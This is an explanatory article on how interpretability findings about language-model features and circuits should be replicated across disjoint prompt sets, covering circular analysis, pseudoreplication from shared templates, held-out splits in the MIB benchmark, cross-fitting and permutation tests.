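# Replication standards for interpretability findings across separate prompt sets

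## What it means for a feature or circuit to recur

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks, particularly language models, arrive at their outputs. Researchers pick out part of a model and try to establish what it does. A typical finding is that the part becomes active, or performs a certain job, whenever the model processes a certain kind of text. Researchers generalise this claim from a few hundred or a few thousand examples to far more text than anyone has run through the model. One way to check the generalisation is to look for the same part at work in examples that had no role in finding it.

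### Features

A prompt is the text a model receives, such as "The capital of France is". The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. In a small model, one layer has several hundred activations at the token "France".

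Single entries in the list, called neurons, are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues. Researchers therefore also look at directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They call a neuron or direction a feature when it seems to respond to one concept. For example, Anthropic's 2024 announcement *Golden Gate Claude* describes a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic strengthened that activation, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

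Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to represent a model's activations as a few active features out of thousands. Its first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all zero, and its second layer rebuilds the activations from the nonzero ones. For instance, one SAE in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) represents the 2,048 activations at each token as at most 50 active features out of 32,768.

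Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and the features an SAE finds depend on the text it was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. So a researcher who uses an SAE relies on its training text even before choosing test prompts.

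### Circuits and the indirect object task

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. The components are mostly attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. An edge is a connection between two components, such as the path from a head in layer 5 to a head in layer 8. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

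Much of the evidence about circuits comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, was 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

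The IOI task is convenient because its single-token answer makes scoring easy and a researcher can vary the names, places, objects and sentence frame at will. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives these reasons for choosing it again. But the task is very unrepresentative of what language models do, so any claim that a replication result on IOI carries over to messier behaviour is an assumption.

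Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its activity. Setting the activity to zero is crude, and Wang and colleagues found it noisy, so they replaced the activity with its average over sentences that had the same frame but three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name occurs twice. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else took over the copying.

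Patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. The researcher runs the model on the sentence above (the "clean" prompt) but sets one edge to the value it has on a "corrupted" prompt, in which Sally gives the drink instead of John. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, the edge contributed to that preference.

Patching every edge one at a time is slow, so Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed a faster approximation, edge attribution patching, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The method, now standard, multiplies the change in an edge's activation between the clean and the corrupted prompt by the gradient of the performance measure, which is how steeply the measure responds to a small change in that activation. The researcher averages this score over many prompt pairs and keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute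 values. On one small model, the estimated effects correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27), although the method still recovered known circuits well.

Once there is a candidate circuit, the standard check is faithfulness: how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

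f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N the full model, C the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit reach 87% of the full model's logit difference, on a slightly simpler version of the measure.

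### What a recurrence claim has to state

A recurrence claim holds that a model uses the same feature or circuit across a stated population of prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes one, which Willison (2025) summarises as saying that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. No result could count as a failed replication of this summary, because it doesn't specify how similar the circuits must be or which prompts it covers.

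Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this kind of vagueness is common and that researchers should name the exact quantity they claim to have measured. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. One recurrent pattern was to test a single set of prompts and then state the finding without limiting it to those prompts. The exact share means little because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", but readers of these papers will recognise the pattern. A testable claim of recurrence must specify what recurs, the population of prompts, the measure of agreement, and the level of agreement expected by chance.

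A replication can test whether a feature, a set of edges or a function recurs. Feature 4,012 of a fixed SAE is the same feature on every prompt set, so the only question is whether it behaves the same way. For a set of edges, researchers usually rerun the whole search on the new prompts and compare the result with the original set. A function is defined more loosely. "The model finds the repeated name and copies the other one" could stay true while different heads do the copying, as the backup heads did after the ablation. Researchers disagree about which of these objects should replicate, partly because of non-identifiability, meaning that several different explanations fit all the available evidence equally well.

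The population is the set of prompts the claim is about, including the ones nobody ran. Wang and colleagues precisely define theirs as 15 templates (fixed sentence frames with slots) filled with random names, places and items. Even a small departure from these templates can change the model's behavior. When they added a middle sentence that also repeated "Mary", the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. If the method involves patching, the population must also include the corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corruption swaps a name for a random one, the task changes from simply producing the indirect object to choosing it over a random name.

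Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the same idea as a formula. Let S(e, x, x′) be the effect of patching edge e on clean prompt x with corrupted prompt x′. What circuit discovery tries to estimate is then

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)],

the average effect over the whole population of prompt pairs, and any actual dataset gives only a sample from it. When they computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, without the gradient shortcut, the standard deviation of an edge's effect from prompt to prompt was often about half its mean. An edge can therefore matter on average and do rather little on a good many individual prompts. "On average across these prompts" and "whenever the model meets such a prompt" are separate claims, and most circuit methods can support only the weaker one.

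Judging whether a feature or circuit recurs requires a numerical measure of agreement. For a feature, it might be the difference in mean activation between prompts with the concept and prompts without it, computed on each set. For two sets of edges, the common choice is the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both sets. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 score only 50/150, or 0.33. For a function, the natural measure is the faithfulness of the old circuit on the new prompts.

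These measures can disagree. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still reproduce the model's behaviour poorly. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other texts, reports a starker case in one model, Gemma-3-12B. Its circuits for open-ended grading were much the same on separate halves of the prompts, but their faithfulness was near zero, so a stable result from an attribution method isn't necessarily correct.

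The overlap between two circuits should be compared with a chance level, which is the part papers most easily omit. The useful chance level is the agreement one would see if the claimed effect were absent but everything else about the model and the prompts stayed the same. Statisticians call the spread of such values a null distribution, and permutation tests are one way to build it. Drawing edges at random probably sets the chance level too low. Two random sets of 100 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small share 0.3 edges on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.0015, so almost any overlap looks impressive by comparison. But some edges are likely to matter for nearly any English sentence, and these would appear in both circuits whatever the task was.

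*Judge Circuits* comes close to stating all four. The object is the 100 highest-scoring edges, and the population is the available prompt pairs for one model on one task. The measure is the Jaccard index between circuits from two random halves of those pairs, over ten random splits. The chance level is below 7% throughout. Readers can dispute these choices because the paper reports them.

### Three kinds of disjoint prompt set

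Two prompt sets are disjoint when no prompt appears in both. This is a weak condition because the sets may still share templates, vocabulary and an author. What researchers can learn from a replication depends on how much the sets share.

The easiest way to get disjoint sets is to split one pool at random, though both sets will then share any peculiarities of the pool. In a typical case, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring its features and 20% for a final test, so no feature is tested on the text used to select it. *Less Sycophancy* likewise sets aside 50 of the 250 prompts in each of seven domains. For IOI, the discovery set (the prompts used to find the circuit) might have Mary and John going to the store, with Anna and Tom replacing them in the test set.

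A more demanding test keeps the task and changes the templates. "At the office Mary and John found a parcel, and John passed it to" requires the same inference with different wording and the names in other positions. Some designs fall between this and a plain split. The private IOI test set in *MIB* uses names and objects that appear in none of the public training or test prompts, which rules out a circuit that works only for certain words. For arithmetic, the same benchmark phrases every problem in six templates.

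The third option is to use a different kind of text. If the discovery prompts were one-line exercises, the new prompts could be dialogue from novels. They could also be in another language, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku example. The two sets may then have little in common beyond the concept or task itself. A failure to replicate is also harder to interpret, because the model may handle the new text differently, or the new prompts may not pose quite the same task.

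Papers tend to describe all three as "held-out" data. Passing on a random split shows that a feature recurs across samples from one pool of prompts, but not whether it would recur in a new sentence frame.

### Recurrence across training runs

Researchers also ask whether a feature or circuit reappears when they retrain the SAE or the model from a different random starting point (a "seed"). This differs from recurrence across prompt sets, where only the text changes. Retraining produces a new network, so researchers first have to decide which of its parts correspond to which parts of the old one.

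Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared large SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed, and found only 30% of features in common. The share depends on the SAE's size, falling in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) from 92% with 512 features to 55% with 32,768. It also depends on how recurrence is measured. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired features from differently seeded SAEs on image models and found that ablating either member changed the output in nearly the same way for between 12% and 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. Language models themselves also vary between training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small ones up to 50 times each and found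 that the attention heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match between runs.

The finding that a feature responds to legal language can hold on every prompt set anyone tries, even if the feature has no counterpart in another SAE. Without a counterpart, the feature could not be considered the one true unit in which the model represents the law, but replication across prompts could never have shown that it was.

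Which statistics can support the claim that a feature or circuit recurs across a population of prompts? And should researchers have to show the result on a second, disjoint prompt set before others accept it?

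## Separating the prompts used for discovery from the prompts used for testing

A search for features nearly always finds a candidate. Suppose a researcher wants to find a feature for legal language. They run the model on legal and non-legal prompts, compute each SAE feature's difference in mean activation between the two groups, and keep the feature with the largest difference. That feature may respond to legal language, or it may have been selected because of noise, meaning anything about these particular prompts that happened to raise its activation in one group or lower it in the other. Testing the feature on the same prompts can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researcher chose it for its large difference on those prompts.

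### The best of 16,000 noise features

Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features, none related to law. Every true difference is zero, but the measured differences scatter around zero by chance. This scatter is usually measured in standard errors, where one standard error is roughly the typical distance between a measured difference and its true value. If the researcher had named one feature in advance, a difference of 4 standard errors or more would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tries. But the researcher instead picks the largest of 16,000 differences, which will average about 4 standard errors if the features vary independently. The researcher should therefore expect to find a feature that looks very convincingly related to law, even though none is.

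On fresh prompts, the same feature has an expected difference of zero, because it ranked first on the old prompts only by chance. The new difference is as likely to be negative as positive. In a real SAE, the figure of 4 would shift somewhat, since correlations between features lower the expected maximum and rare, very large activations can raise it. The expected difference on fresh prompts would still be zero.

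Researchers often test a shortlist of features instead of only the top one. The top 100 of the 16,000 noise features all show differences above roughly 2.5 standard errors on the discovery prompts, so all 100 would pass a test at the 0.05 level there. On fresh prompts, about 5 of the 100 pass, because a feature with no effect passes such a test 5% of the time. A paper could truthfully report that five features "replicated on held-out prompts" even though all five passed by chance. A separate test set removes the bias introduced by the search, but researchers still have to correct for the number of features they test on it.

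The search also inflates the measured differences of real features. Suppose a feature has a true difference of 3 standard errors and the researcher keeps anything above 4. Favourable noise lifts the feature above that threshold about 16% of the time, and its measured difference in those cases averages 4.5. On fresh prompts, the average is about 3. Some shrinkage between the discovery set and the test set is therefore normal and doesn't count against a feature. Similarly, a circuit made of the highest-scoring edges will tend to have too high a faithfulness score on the discovery set, because some of those edges scored highly due to the particular prompts in that set.

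### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists ran into this problem well before interpretability researchers did. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in about 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers typically select the voxels that respond to some condition and then analyse those in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call an analysis "circular" if its assumptions distort its results. The main case is "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to select voxels and to test them, with a test statistic that isn't independent of the selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them, or 42%. Another 20 papers gave too little detail to judge. They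 didn't conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not rest on the distorted result, and they couldn't measure the size of each distortion.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large the bias can get when the data used for selection are also used for testing. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but accuracy was just as high when they fed random numbers through the same steps. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to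 chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object was about 75%, still significantly above chance. The original analysis had therefore mixed a real finding with a spurious one, and its output gave no way to tell them apart.

A researcher studying a language model might pick the 50 SAE features that best separate true from false statements across all their prompts, then train a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) on half the prompts and test it on the other half. The train-test split looks clean, but the test isn't independent because the researcher already used the test prompts to choose the probe's inputs. Training and testing a probe on the same prompts is worse. As Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out, a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can always separate 100 points into two groups, even if both groups come from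 the same distribution. A probe that reads 2,048 activations can perfectly sort several hundred prompts by randomly assigned labels.

Careful statistics at the selection stage don't remove the bias from testing on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and silent in condition D. They located it by its difference between A and D, properly correcting for the number of voxels. The search found the right region, but some voxels at its edge were included partly because noise had raised their activity in condition A. When they then compared A with B on the same data, 20 of 100 simulations showed a significant difference at the 0.05 level, four times the proper rate. An interpretability researcher would risk the same error by choosing features that separate French from English prompts and then using the same French prompts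 to test whether those features respond more to French than to Spanish.

Selection can bias results even when nobody selects on the effect of interest. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which a population of neurons shows no overall change after a manipulation. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity beforehand and find that activity rose in the quiet neurons and fell in the active ones. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron whose first measurement was low partly by chance will usually measure higher the next time. Anyone who groups SAE features by their activation on baseline prompts and then measures the change from that same baseline will see the same pattern.

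The best-known dispute over circular analysis concerned personality research. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noted that many papers reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and questionnaire scores. Both measurements are usually noisy enough that even a perfect underlying relationship should give an observed correlation of no more than about 0.74. They wrote to the researchers behind 55 papers and got details on 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels that correlated with the questionnaire, then reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 such studies on pure noise, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels, and obtained very high correlations. To show the same problem outside neuroscience, they searched 3,315 stocks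 over ten trading days for those that correlated best with the temperature on an Alaskan island, averaged them, and got a correlation of −0.87.

Two replies matter for applying this lesson elsewhere. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, objected that many of these studies had run only one test, across the whole brain, and that the correlations they plotted afterwards only described its result. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples and strict thresholds. With few participants, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, so the ones that pass are nearly all overestimates.

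Both replies have merit. A researcher who tests all 16,000 features at once, with a suitable correction, can validly claim without a second prompt set that one of them differs between legal and non-legal prompts. But the search still exaggerates the size of the difference, and neither reply fixes that. Yarkoni's argument suggests that more prompts would help. With a hundred times as many independent prompts, the feature with the largest difference due to chance would still be about 4 standard errors from zero, but each standard error would be a tenth as large. The feature would look just as significant, but its difference in activation would also be about a tenth as large.

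### Prompts that share a template

Testing on a second prompt set assumes that its noise is independent of the first set's, which a random split doesn't guarantee. Suppose a researcher fills each of ten templates with a hundred combinations of names and places, then randomly splits the 1,000 prompts into a discovery set and a test set. Every template ends up in both sets. A feature that responds to the word "store", or to a comma in ninth position, will behave the same way in both, so a finding based on that feature will appear to replicate.

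Statisticians can put a number on how much information such prompts carry. Let *n* be the number of prompts, *m* the number from each template, and *r* the correlation between two prompts from the same template, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between templates. If the prompts were independent and each had variance σ², their average would have variance σ²/*n*. But each prompt is correlated with the *m* − 1 others from its template, and the variance of the average grows to

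(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

A smaller number of independent prompts would give an average with exactly this variance. That number is the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With 1,000 prompts, 100 per template and r = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the prompts provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The true standard error is 4.6 times the one calculated by treating all 1,000 as independent. If the legal prompts come from ten templates and the non-legal prompts from ten others, a feature with no connection to law would pass a test at the 0.05 level that assumes independence about two-thirds of the time.

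Writing more prompts from the same templates barely helps. With ten templates and *r* = 0.2, the effective sample size can never exceed 10/0.2 = 50, even with a million prompts. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 100 templates raises the effective sample size to 357. The value 0.2 is only an illustration, since *r* differs between features. A researcher can estimate it by comparing the spread between template averages with the spread within each template. If each template appears once with the concept and once without it, much of the template's effect cancels in the subtraction. The relevant *r* is then that of the differences, which may be much smaller.

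Pseudoreplication is the treatment of correlated observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%. In interpretability research, it can arise in many ways besides the use of templates. For example, an SAE produces a separate set of activations at every token, so a researcher can get 10,000 data points from 200 prompts, but the sample still covers only 200 prompts.

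Psycholinguists have worried about a version of this problem since the 1960s. An experiment might test whether people read nouns faster than verbs, using 30 participants and 20 words of each kind. The traditional analysis treated the participants as a sample from a larger population, but it treated the 40 words as though they were the only nouns and verbs in the language. If a few of the chosen verbs happened to be awkward, the experiment would show a difference between nouns and verbs, and a new group of participants reading the same words would show it again. Clark (1973), building on Coleman (1964), named this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain that there are far too many possible words and sentences to list, so an experiment's materials have to count as a sample, just as its participants do. Correcting for the error isn't simple. Forster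 and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated several tests and found that even a stricter rule for declaring an effect could produce false positives above the nominal rate. They recommended checking how much the items vary and choosing the test based on the result.

The fallacy is more serious in interpretability because the usual study has only one participant, the model. Running the model twice on the same prompt gives the same activations, so only the choice of prompts varies. Wang and colleagues defined the population for the IOI circuit as 15 named templates, and a claim about those templates does not commit the fallacy. A researcher commits it by extending the result to indirect objects in English while keeping the standard error calculated for the 15 templates.

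### Splitting by template

The remedy is to assign each template, with all its prompts, to either discovery or testing. With 15 IOI templates, ten might go to discovery and five to testing. A feature that responds to some quirk of the discovery templates then won't score higher on the test set because of that quirk. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend the same approach for brain data. Measurements within one scanner run are correlated over time, so they put each whole run into one half of the data or the other.

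The analysis of the test set should also account for the templates. The simplest way is to average the results within each template and use those averages as the data. Five test templates then give five data points, which reflects how little the researcher has sampled. If the feature has no effect and the templates are independent, the probability that all five averages point in the predicted direction is 1/32, or about 3%. Five templates are therefore just enough to support a claim that the effect exists, but they provide little information about its size.

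Names and objects need to be split between the two sets too. In patching experiments, so do the corrupted prompts, because a test prompt isn't really new if its corrupted partner comes from the discovery set. If one person wrote all the templates, splitting does little to keep that person's writing habits from appearing in both sets, which is one reason to also test on other wordings and kinds of text.

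A test set also loses its value if the researcher keeps going back to it. Someone who finds that a feature fails on the test prompts, adjusts the threshold or the choice of layer, and tries again is now using those prompts for discovery. If they try 20 equally good settings and the errors in the scores are independent, the best score will on average be nearly 1.9 standard errors above its true value. In practice the errors are correlated because all the settings are scored on the same prompts, so the inflation is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

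### How MIB divides its data

The MIB benchmark addresses most of these problems by dividing the data for each task into four parts. Researchers find their circuits or features on the training set, tune their methods, including the choice of threshold or layer, on the validation set, and check progress quickly on a public test set. Mueller and colleagues keep the fourth part, a second test set, private. To get a score on it, researchers upload a finished circuit, or a feature together with its location in the model, and the benchmark's software evaluates it.

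| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Science questions (easy) | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Science questions (hard) | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| Questions about the colour of an object | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

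For IOI, Mueller and colleagues collected 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and divided the templates and words into four disjoint groups, one for each part of the data. This is a stricter separation than having no prompts in common. They also fixed the corrupted partner of every prompt in advance, so that two methods can't get different scores merely because they were tested on different corruptions. In the colour questions, when a corrupted prompt needs a different noun, it is taken from another question in the same part.

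The effective sample size is still worth calculating. If the 43 templates are split evenly among the four parts, each part has about 11. With r = 0.2, the 1,000 private IOI prompts would then be equivalent to about 53 independent prompts, and the 10,000 training prompts to only slightly more. With only six arithmetic templates, it is hard to give each part its own. For the colour questions, the small number of test prompts limits the effective sample size.

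Mueller and colleagues found little difference between the two test sets on IOI. Plain edge attribution patching on GPT-2 small scored 1.20 on the public prompts and 1.26 on the private ones. The score is the average faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit sometimes favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The similar scores are mildly reassuring about the method, since neither set shares templates or names with the training prompts. They are weaker evidence that the private set is unnecessary, because researchers had not yet been able to tune their methods against the public one.

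*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. For each model and task, they uploaded either nine circuits, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model's components, or a list of importance scores from which the organisers could build the nine. The organisers computed every reported circuit score on private prompts, so no team could have picked its edges by looking at those prompts.

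The leaderboard remains open, and each returned score gives a little information about the hidden prompts. A team that submitted a hundred variants and kept the best would be selecting on the private set without reading it. This is a minor worry with three teams, but it would grow with the benchmark's popularity. The usual defences are to limit submissions or replace the private set periodically. MIB tests a finished circuit on new prompts but doesn't rerun the search on them to see whether it finds the same edges, which is a different kind of replication.

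### What splitting costs and how cross-fitting helps

Splitting the prompts protects against false discoveries, but it leaves fewer prompts for the search, which then misses more real features. For example, a feature whose true difference is 4 standard errors on the full set has an even chance of clearing a cut-off of 4 standard errors. Halving the discovery set makes standard errors about 1.4 times as large, so the same difference is only 2.8 standard errors and the chance falls to 12%.

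In interpretability, the difficulty of setting prompts aside for testing depends on where the prompts come from. A program can easily fill a template with new names, so a shortage of prompts is rarely a good reason to skip the split. New templates take more work, and natural text that fits a narrow behaviour may be scarce. As the effective sample size shows, the supply of templates and natural text also determines how much researchers can learn from the data. Someone who splits ten templates evenly between discovery and testing is left with the equivalent of about 24 independent prompts for discovery.

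Cross-fitting recovers part of the loss by using each template for both discovery and testing, in different rounds. The researcher sorts the ten templates into five pairs, runs the whole search on four of the pairs, and tests the winning feature on the fifth. They repeat this until each pair has been held out once. Each search now uses 80% of the templates instead of 50%, and every template helps test a feature the researcher chose without it. The final estimate is the average of the five test results. With 16,000 noise features, each round would produce a winner at about 4 standard errors, but the average on the held-out pairs would still be around zero.

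This works only if every step that uses the data is repeated in every round. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who call the procedure by its older name, cross-validation, stress that the selection must be redone each time. If the researcher picks the 50 best features once, using all ten templates, and rotates the templates only when training the probe, the probe will again decode random numbers with 90% accuracy.

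The five searches in cross-fitting may pick five different features, in which case the average describes how well the search procedure works rather than how any one feature behaves. A researcher who wants to make a claim about feature 4,012 should report how many rounds selected it. If only two of the five did, the claim needs a plain test on new templates. The rounds also aren't independent, since any two searches share six of their eight templates, so five successes are weaker evidence than five separate studies would be. The result also depends somewhat on how the templates are paired, and a researcher who repeats the procedure with other pairings has to decide how to combine the results.

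A researcher can sometimes avoid splitting the data by choosing features on grounds unrelated to the test, such as taking a feature from an earlier study that used different text, or keeping only features that are active enough to measure. Selecting by activity can still bias the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider selecting by the sum of two condition averages and then testing the difference between them. If there are 900 legal prompts and 100 non-legal ones, the non-legal average is much noisier, so the features with the highest sums tend to be ones whose non-legal average came out too high by chance. The selection then makes the legal responses look weaker than they are. Using equal numbers of prompts in the two groups removes this bias if the prompts are independent and equally noisy. A researcher who can't establish that should split the data.

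## Permutation tests when thousands of features are searched

When a feature is found by searching through 16,000 candidates, the null distribution has to reflect that search. A permutation test builds this distribution from the researcher's own data by repeatedly shuffling the prompt labels and rerunning the analysis, including the search. Ronald Fisher described the idea in 1935, but it only became practical once the price of computing fell.

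### A small case by hand

Suppose a feature's activations are 5, 6, 7 and 9 on four legal prompts and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four non-legal ones. The researcher first chooses a statistic, a number that grows with the strength of the effect, such as the difference between the two means, which here is 6.75 − 2.5 = 4.25. The researcher then keeps the eight activations fixed, reassigns the four "legal" and four "non-legal" labels in every possible way, and counts how many labelings give a difference of at least 4.25.

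There are 70 ways to label eight prompts with four of each kind. The real labeling puts the four highest activations in the legal group, so no other labeling gives as large a difference. The next-largest difference, 3.75, comes from swapping the 5 and the 4. The p-value is the share of labelings whose difference is at least as large as the real one, which is 1/70, or about 0.014. This test is one-sided, so a researcher who would also have reported a large difference in the other direction has to count the mirror-image labeling too, which gives 2/70.

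If the feature has nothing to do with law, the labels are arbitrary and all 70 labelings were equally likely. The test doesn't assume a bell curve, and the p-value would still be 1/70 if the 9 were a 900. This is convenient for SAE features, which are inactive on most text and occasionally very active.

Eight prompts are far too few for a search of 16,000 features. Each noise feature has a 1 in 70 chance of separating the groups perfectly in the expected direction, so about 229 would do so.

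### Why p is never zero

With 50 legal and 50 non-legal prompts there are about 10²⁹ labelings, so the researcher draws a random sample of them. If B is the number of shuffles and b the number whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The added ones in (b + 1)/(B + 1) count the real labeling as one of the possible labelings. If the feature has no effect, the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, so the probability that it ranks in the top b + 1 is exactly (b + 1)/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and its conditions.

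Many programs compute b/B instead, and Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain the problem with this in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 shuffles and no real effect, b/B is 0.05 or less in 2 of 21 cases, nearly twice the nominal rate. The problem is much worse in a large search. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and none of the genes has an effect, about 30 will still beat every shuffle and get a p-value of exactly zero. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove them, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. The same test on 16,000 SAE features would produce about 16 of these false positives.

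### Exchangeability and shared templates

Shuffling labels is valid only if they would be interchangeable in the absence of an effect, a property called exchangeability. In *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) define data as exchangeable if rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is slightly weaker than independence, since observations that are all equally correlated are also exchangeable.

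Prompts that share templates usually violate this assumption. In the earlier example of ten legal and ten non-legal templates, all the prompts from one template have the same label. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts splits each template across both groups, so the quirks of each template cancel out in the shuffled data but not in the real data. The null distribution is then too narrow, roughly what it would be if the prompts were independent. A feature unrelated to law therefore passes far too often, just as it does in a conventional test that ignores the templates. The correction depends on how the labels are distributed across the templates.

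If every template has both legal and non-legal prompts, the researcher can shuffle labels only within each template. For example, "The ___ arrived on Tuesday" could be filled with "subpoena" and "affidavit" for the legal prompts and "parcel" and "sofa" for the non-legal ones. The template then affects the feature equally in both groups in every shuffle. Ten templates with two legal and two non-legal prompts each allow 6¹⁰ labelings, about 60 million, which is more than enough for a permutation test.

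When prompts come in matched pairs, a permutation test can flip the signs of the differences in activation. For example, the researcher subtracts a feature's activation on "The parcel arrived on Tuesday" from its activation on "The subpoena arrived on Tuesday". If the legal word has no effect, the difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so each shuffle reverses the signs of a random subset of the differences. Ten independent pairs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns. Winkler and colleagues note that flipping signs requires differences that are independent and symmetric around zero. Pairs from one template aren't independent, so the researcher should flip their signs together. Five templates then give 32 patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32.

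When each template has only one label, as with ten legal templates and ten others, labels have to be shuffled across whole templates. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 templates evenly. With three templates per label there are only 20, so even a perfect result gives p = 0.05. Templates should also contribute equal numbers of prompts, because the average of 100 prompts varies less than the average of five and the two aren't interchangeable. *Multi-level block permutation*, a neuroimaging paper on shuffling data with nested groups, acknowledges that these restrictions unavoidably reduce statistical power. More prompts from the same templates won't restore much of it, because they add little to the effective sample size.

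These repairs support different conclusions. Shuffling within templates treats the templates as fixed, so a strong effect in two templates out of ten can produce a small p-value. Flipping whole templates treats them as a sample from a larger population, so the effect has to be reasonably consistent across templates to produce a small p-value. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* makes the same distinction for brain recordings and recommends flipping the sign of each participant's entire curve. The template-level test is the right one for claiming that an effect recurs across a population of sentence frames.

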